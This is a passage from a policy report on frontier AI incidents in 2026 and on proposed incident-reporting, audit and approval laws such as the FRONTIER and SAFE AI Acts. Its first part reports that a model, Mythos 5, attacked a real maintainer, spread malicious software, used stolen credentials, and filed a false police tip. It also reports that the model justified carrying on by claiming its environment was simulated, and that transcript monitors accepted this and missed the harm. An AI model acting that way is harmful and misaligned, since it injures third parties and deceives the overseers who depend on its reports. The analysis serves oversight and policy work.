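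Järviniemi and colleagues at the institute replayed the situation in simulation and changed the information given to the model. Mythos 5 did not attack less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person. It should have done so if it had attacked only because it took the maintainer for a fictional character. Anthropic, in its own assessment, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", so neither organisation treated it as an innocent misunderstanding.

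Replays can show which facts change a model's behaviour, but they cannot establish its motive. A model may not believe a statement that its target is real, and in a replay that statement is false. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's replays but also said more often that they were being tested, so they might have attacked less because they suspected a test.

Anthropic had reached similar conclusions in September about a different incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the software, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated. Researchers reran it from points in the original transcript and made it clearer that the environment was real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often, but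 its actions changed little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Other experiments cast doubt on what Mythos 5 had written. When researchers showed the same evidence to fresh copies of the model, without the earlier part of the task, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Mythos 5 was also more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Anthropic's interpretability tools gave only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state.

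A transcript can also make a model look better than it is. In another incident, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified the target as real. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped only by chance the first time.

These findings led Anthropic to correct its first account. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said that the models appeared to believe their targets were part of a simulation. In September it wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It attributed those claims to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. Anthropic could have been just as quick if it had reported what the models did without trying to explain why. The EU's Code of Practice already lets a company list what it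 does not yet know and update its report later.

### What a sound investigation needs

Anthropic's first search missed an incident, so outside investigators need access to more than the records a company has already judged relevant. Anthropic agreed to give METR wide-ranging access to investigate the four incidents independently, including access to transcripts from outside the periods in which they occurred. Anthropic employees may share confidential information with METR. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. The outside reviewers of the Hugging Face attack had only six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they examined.

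Investigators also need to run the exact version of the model that caused the incident. In Anthropic's simulated version of its repository incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. If a developer deleted or replaced the old version, investigators would have to draw conclusions from a model that behaves differently. This is a reason to require companies to preserve the model as well as the logs.

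Records of what a model did deserve more weight than its explanation of why. Anthropic tested new monitors that review transcripts after the fact and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 repository incident. The monitors accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated, so they identified no real harm. Investigators who use AI to read millions of transcripts, as Anthropic did, risk the same error. Network logs are less vulnerable to it because they record whether data reached an outside server. Publishing the evidence also helps. Anthropic released the full transcript of the repository incident, so outside researchers can challenge its interpretation.

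### Does disclosure punish the candid?

Developers who search carefully find more to report. Coverage such as *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) followed Anthropic's report, and a rival that had never searched its transcripts would have avoided such headlines. Companies have a reason not to search if reporting what they find brings embarrassment and investigations they would otherwise avoid.

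The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry gives this argument some support. In mid-October 2026 the commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the commission wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

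The commission's inquiry is weak evidence that regulators singled out companies for being candid. Both companies had published detailed accounts of their failures, but the inquiry began in the summer, before Anthropic's October report, and the commission said that people at other AI companies had also received demands for testimony. OpenAI would have attracted attention even if it had published nothing, because Hugging Face had announced its breach before OpenAI admitted responsibility. Detailed accounts can still help investigators. The commission is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, and a company that says little about safety leaves fewer statements to check for deception.

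Developers have the strongest incentive to keep quiet about small incidents, because outsiders often notice the larger ones, as Hugging Face did. Even the operator of a link-shortening service noticed Claude's activity, but nobody in Philadelphia was likely to trace a tip in a spam folder to Anthropic.

Suppose, with invented figures, that reporting an incident costs a company $1 million in fines, legal fees and lost business, and that hiding it costs $3 million if someone else exposes it. Hiding is then cheaper on average if the chance of exposure is below one in three. If the law cut the cost of a prompt report to $200,000, hiding would be cheaper only if the chance was below one in 15. But lenient treatment of reports does little to change the position of a company that never looks for incidents, because it has nothing to hide and can truthfully say that it did not know.

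When a company discloses an incident, some of the benefit goes to others rather than to the company itself. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records and eventually find an incident that had gone unnoticed since January. Other companies, including those that publish nothing themselves, could learn from Anthropic's reports in the same way.

### Compulsory reporting

If every developer had to report incidents, no company would stand out just for reporting them. The rule would work only if it also required companies to look for incidents. It could require them to keep the transcripts of all runs in which an agent can reach outside systems, and to check them within a fixed number of days. Companies should also report how many runs they checked and how, because ten incidents found in a thorough search of 481 million transcripts may be more reassuring than one found in a sample of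 a thousand.

Anthropic's four kinds of case also need more than one form of report. A false statement to the police deserves an individual notice to the police within days. Developers could report hundreds of shortened web addresses as a quarterly count, which would also spare smaller developers useless paperwork.

### Confidential reports, as in aviation

Aviation combines compulsory and confidential reporting. In the United States, operators must report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates causes but does not punish anyone. Lawyers cannot use the board's accident reports as evidence in a suit for damages. For less serious events, pilots and other aviation staff can send confidential reports to NASA, which removes names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator normally waives its penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported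 it to NASA within ten days, but this does not apply to crimes or accidents.

A similar channel could help AI developers and their staff share near misses, such as an agent that found a way out of a sandbox but did not use it. The reports should go to a body that does not bring cases against the companies. Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation, because there are thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers. A description of an unusual incident might identify the company. Removing the identifying details could protect the company but would also remove what other developers need to fix the same fault.

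A developer should have to notify affected parties separately, even when its report to the government stays confidential. If Anthropic had sent its report only to a confidential database, other developers might have learned about the false tip while the Philadelphia police remained unaware of it.

### Protection for prompt reports

The US aviation regulator also has a programme for companies. An airline that discovers its own accidental violation, stops it, reports it promptly and agrees to a lasting fix can usually avoid a fine. It normally has to report the violation before the regulator learns of it. An equivalent for AI could reduce penalties for developers that search properly, tell the affected parties and preserve the evidence.

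The protection would need limits. It should shield the company from penalties for the incident but not for false statements about it, and injured people should keep their right to sue. It should also end if the company keeps reporting the same failure without fixing it. Otherwise, a company could use reports to avoid penalties while letting the failure continue.

The time limit would have to run from discovery, because otherwise a company that found an old incident would have no reason to report it. That would be fair to a developer that had searched properly and still missed something, as Anthropic did with the January incident. A developer that had not checked its transcripts on time should lose the protection, even if it reported what it found quickly.

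## Proposals to require outside audits or government approval

In almost all the arrangements described so far, the developer decides whether its model is safe enough to release, and others can only question that decision or act afterwards. During 2026, lawmakers and companies proposed rules that would give an auditor or a government a say in the decision. The proposals differ most in who bears the burden of proof. When the evidence is inconclusive, a model can be released if officials have to prove that it is dangerous, but not if the developer has to prove that it is safe.

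### Federal control without a licensing law

The White House issued an executive order on advanced AI at the start of June 2026. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement.

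On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Rep. Lieu, a California congressman, wants to require a kill switch for AI systems. His office identifies the models as Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and says the department "had to awkwardly use an export law" because the models' hacking abilities were so advanced. Congress wrote export law mainly to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign adversaries, so the law has no test for whether a model is safe to sell at home. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

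Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. A company can legally refuse to share a model early, but it now knows that the government can take that model off the market. The Information reported in November that officials would not release information about how the framework works (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Developers face something close to an approval requirement, and the public does not know what they have to show.

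### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviews it line by line. The blueprint would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block the model. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline for any reason, including a shortage of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

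Khan calls this "a mandate whose failure mode is automatic permission". If three companies submitted models in the same month and CAISI had the staff to test only one, the other two could go on sale untested. She suggests that a missed deadline should lead to a limited extension instead. She grants that OpenAI's design has a legitimate purpose, since it keeps a single government censor from standing between a company and its customers. OpenAI would also keep developers liable for severe harms, but Khan points out that paying damages after a catastrophe does not undo it.

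The blueprint would also require annual outside audits and override state laws that cover the same risks. Khan's main worry is that California's law would be gone years before its replacement worked. Congress can cancel state laws in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop ways of measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a testing system modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The company's draft bill, which leaked in October, would give the government narrower powers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people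 or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Anthropic said the draft reflected what it had advocated since June.

Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. In June, for example, Commerce used export law to force the withdrawal of two models without having to show that mass deaths were imminent. But a company that loses its best products for 19 days has good reason to want a clear legal test, and so does anyone who worries about officials using vague powers against a company they dislike.

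### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the first detailed federal bill on outside audits. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sorts developers into three groups. Any company that trains a model above California's computing threshold must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows that framework.

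The strictest duties apply to very large developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They must hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their framework and safeguards are good enough. This addresses a weakness in SB 53, California's disclosure law, which a company can comply with by following a poor framework. The assessor examines internal use as well as public releases, and can see unredacted records and interview staff. It reports to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months.

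The assessor must judge whether safeguards are adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model is expected to bring $10 billion in benefits and that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The benefits then outweigh the risk if the chance of catastrophe is below 1%. If competent experts' estimates of that chance range from 0.1% to 3%, the expected loss ranges from $1 billion to $30 billion, and the model could pass or fail depending on which estimate the assessor uses. Optimistic estimates of the benefits also make a model more likely to pass, and the developer is in the best position to supply them.

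An assessor that finds a problem recommends corrections. The company has 14 days to describe its response, and the assessor then has seven days to give an opinion on whether the response is adequate. The company can be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond, but the bill lists no fine for leaving the problem uncorrected. Later regulations would determine when correction is compulsory. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the text, calls it "a visibility bill at heart", though one with heavy penalties.

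If an assessor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can issue an emergency order suspending the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators can go to prison. The company can demand a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.

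The bill also closes a gap that the Hugging Face intrusion exposed. It counts loss of control as a critical safety incident even if no one is hurt, so OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report its escaped agents.

The proposal dates from 23 July and had five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version, but the two are still talking.

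### The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes this as a full licensing system that would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Private verification organisations would do the testing, as under the FRONTIER Act. Schiff had argued in September that independent monitors inside AI companies were one of the most promising ideas, but that only legislation could impose them on every company (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

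The SAFE AI Act would have the government do the testing itself. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, the only Republican, announced an outline of the bill on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before staff or customers used them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Unlike METR at Anthropic, these evaluators would not need the company's permission to stay.

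The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have a claim even if nobody at the developer intended the attack. CAISI could cap how fast companies' models grow in capability and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let the agency ban fully automated AI research.

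Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it passed, although the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost at once. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. At that rate, 18 months would bring as much progress as 34 months used to. Any of these bills that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

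None of the three current versions would override stronger state laws, a change from the summer. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have suspended some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and the July text would have barred new state requirements on disclosure, auditing and incident reporting. In September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), senators were negotiating a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state laws. Supporters of a single national law, such as Representative Scott Peters (quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte), want to spare companies from following up to fifty sets of rules.

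### California's AB 1 and SB 27

California's legislators introduced a package of AI bills on 7 December. One of them, AB 1 (the ASSURE Act), would amend SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, summarises it as the existing law with embedded evaluators, real enforcement and tougher requirements throughout. The bill would lower the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations, the same as the EU's, treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, and set up a state centre for frontier AI preparedness. It also has a section on emergency shutdown. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes the evaluators as independent auditors, whereas the federal SAFE AI Act would have government employees test models.

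SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would instead cap the share of a company's computing power that goes to AI research and development, require minimum spending on safety and security, and make companies wait before using a new model to help build the next. The state could also limit how fast or how far capabilities advance.

When nobody understands the models, these limits have an important advantage over safety tests, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently, but it cannot make its developer's computing use look smaller that way. But limiting the share of computing used for research does not limit the total. Under a 50% limit, a company with a million chips could use 500,000 for research, and if it bought another million it could use a million. Companies would also argue about what counts as research. According to Mowshowitz, an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon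 supported AB 1 but was worried about fractional caps. Mowshowitz endorses both bills but admits that SB 27 could seriously slow progress.

The state's Department of Justice and Attorney General Rob Bonta, who is already suing OpenAI, co-sponsor both bills. The speaker of the State Assembly is a co-author of AB 1, which improves its chances of passing.

| Proposal | Who or what it covers | Who judges, and by what standard | If the model or company falls short | Status in early December 2026 |
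|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | The most capable models | CAISI tests for severe risks and gives advice | The developer publishes the findings and can still release | Company proposal |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with the strictest duties for very large developers | A licensed private assessor decides whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Recommended corrections; suspension if the risk is imminent | In the House; Trahan has revised it |
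| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | A federal regulator approves each release, using private assessors | No release | Announced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models, including those only staff use | Government evaluators test against government standards | The Commerce Secretary can block the model | Discussion draft |
| AB 1 | Models above 10²⁵ operations | Independent evaluators inside the company | Penalties and emergency shutdown | Introduced |
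| SB 27 | Frontier developers | The state sets limits on AI research and on its pace | Penalties | Introduced |

### One doubtful model under three rules

In a hypothetical case, a company has trained a new model and tested whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. Volunteers with the model wrote better plans than volunteers without it, but the trial was small and the difference could be due to chance. In several tests, the model also wrote that it was probably being evaluated. The company's scientists disagree about how dangerous the model is.

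Under a disclosure rule such as SB 53, the company describes these results and releases the model with whatever safeguards its own framework calls for. The law allows the release but prohibits the company from hiding the disagreement in a way that misleads the public. Customers, journalists and rivals learn about the doubt on the day the model goes on sale, and if the model is dangerous, so do people who want to misuse it.

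The July FRONTIER Act would add a well-informed critic, a licensed assessor. The assessor might read the transcripts, conclude that it cannot tell whether the benefits outweigh the risk, and recommend a larger trial and stronger classifiers. The company might agree to improve the classifiers but reply that the trial would take too long, and the assessor might call this inadequate. By then the model might have been on sale for months, because the bill ties the assessor's reports to a calendar rather than to the release. The Secretary of Commerce could intervene only on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, which would be hard to support with doubtful evidence. The public would eventually be able to read the assessor's criticism in a redacted report.

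If the company had to show that the model was safe, it could not release the model on this evidence. It would have to run the larger trial, limit access to biologists whose identity it had checked, or remove the dangerous knowledge and test again. If the model is harmless, doctors and researchers will have lost months of using it. If it is dangerous, the rule will have prevented a disaster that nobody will see, so the regulator will mostly hear complaints about delay.

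A rule that covers only public release would also let the company use the unreleased model internally. The company would get much of the commercial benefit, including help in building the next model, while the risks from AI agents used by employees would remain. For this reason, the SAFE AI Act would require testing before internal use.

### Can officials judge what developers do not understand?

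One objection to government approval is that officials would be ruling on systems that even their developers do not fully understand. OpenAI's blueprint partly answers this objection. The federal government has classified intelligence and expertise in weapons and cyberattacks that no company can match, so it may know better than the developer what help a terrorist would need. It can also compare evidence from several companies, and it can judge whether a product was tested well enough without knowing how it works, as regulators do with medicines.

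Staffing is a more serious problem. Khan estimates from the June House draft that CAISI would get roughly $100 million a year, but thinks it would be short of experts, whom the companies can pay far more. The agency would have to recruit from the laboratories it regulates, so it would need conflict-of-interest rules, which the blueprint does not mention. OpenAI also wanted CAISI to work with the developers on its methods for measuring recursive self-improvement. Khan writes that whoever defines the benchmark for this "defines what counts as dangerous."

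Advocacy groups made a similar argument about standards in a September letter to Senate leaders. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its co-signers, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, wanted binding rules set by the government rather than the companies, and compulsory independent audits. The revised FRONTIER Act would not meet the first demand because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

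### Paying and choosing the auditor

Private auditors would let the government hire fewer experts, but a company that chooses and pays its auditor can usually find a friendly one. The FRONTIER Act's July text and Anthropic's draft both forbid making an auditor's pay depend on the result, but an auditor that is too strict can still expect to lose the next year's contract.

There is good evidence that the way auditors are hired affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a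 fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were far less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

The same reform should be feasible for AI. Commerce could collect a fee from each very large developer and assign the assessor itself. Checking the assessors' work would be harder than having a second technician remeasure a chimney, because there is no agreed way to read a model's intentions. Random assignment also requires a pool of qualified auditors, which Khan says does not meaningfully exist. Because the country has about five frontier laboratories, she thinks the government could do the work directly, perhaps faster and more independently.

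The July text relies on licensing to hold assessors accountable. An assessor can lose its licence if a model it verified had inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the fault and recommended a fix. This gives it a reason to be strict, but also to list every conceivable fault to protect itself, which would make the important ones harder to spot. The bill protects licensed assessors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. An injured person could sue only over death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms would take on the work, since a single mistake could bankrupt them. But a person injured because of an assessor's carelessness could not recover damages from it.

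### Who checks the government?

Officials who can approve or block a model should explain their decisions too, and secrecy makes that difficult. Governments have good reasons to keep some tests secret. A published test for biological weapons could teach attackers what to look for, and developers could train their models to pass it. But these reasons do not justify the government hiding how many models it has tested, how long the testing took, which kinds of risk it looked for, or what it decided.

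A government can wrongly block a safe model or wrongly allow a dangerous one. The first mistake is easier to notice because the developer knows about it and can complain. The July FRONTIER Act includes detailed safeguards against it. The Secretary would have to give written reasons, show the company the information behind the order and notify Congress within three days. A court could review a final order, and Commerce would have to publish it with redactions. An emergency order would be the only way for anyone in the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If such a risk was the reason for the June withdrawal, Commerce could not have used export law for it had the Act been in force.

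When the government clears a dangerous model, the developer has no reason to complain, and outsiders don't know enough to object. The July text does not require the Secretary to publish a decision not to act on a model, but it does require companies to publish redacted versions of their assessors' reports. Commerce can review a redaction that an attorney general considers too broad. Outsiders could therefore at least see that an assessor had objected and ask why the Secretary did nothing. In the current federal system, officials test models in secret under a framework they will not describe, and outsiders have no published report from which to learn of an objection.

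An approval law could require a short public statement for every model, listing the risks tested, the time spent, the decision and any dissent among the evaluators. Congressional committees or the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, could see the secret details. The FRONTIER Act already requires that office to report annually on whether the private assessors are independent, so extending its work to the government's own testing would not require a new institution.

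### The cost of delay

Holding back a useful model has drawbacks. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help defenders repair them, and a month's delay gives anyone who finds the flaws by other means more time to exploit them. Requiring approval also favours companies that can afford to wait, although the bills exempt smaller developers or place fewer requirements on them.

The people who build these models are less opposed to delay than this suggests. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate pause, but a law that gave no official the power to delay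 a release would be hard to reconcile with what they signed.

The drawbacks of waiting for approval depend largely on what the developer can do in the meantime. A regulator could let hospitals and software defenders use a model early, under supervision, while withholding it from the general public. This would preserve many of the model's benefits and produce evidence about ordinary use, which tests before release cannot supply.

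### A burden that nobody can meet

No frontier developer can currently provide strong proof that a model will behave safely. A model may recognise when it is being tested, so passing even a huge number of tests is weak evidence of how it will behave in use. If the law required strong proof, a regulator who applied that standard honestly would not approve any frontier model.

Lawmakers can vary how much proof they require as well as who must provide it. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, while most civil claims need only be more likely true than not. A law could require strong proof of what a developer can show, such as that its monitors cover every internal use, that staff can shut a model down within a minute, and that a thief could not quickly copy the weights. For the model's intentions, where strong proof is impossible, the law could require the best available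 evidence and restrict the release according to how much doubt remained.

This compromise works for risks that grow with the number of users, because a small release does less damage, but not for models that could cause a catastrophe with a single failure. For those models, a strict burden of proof amounts to a ban until somebody finds a better way to test them. Some California legislators have openly proposed a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI in the December package, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Opponents can at least argue about a moratorium on its merits, whereas an approval standard that no one can meet would have the same effect without any legislator having voted for a ban.
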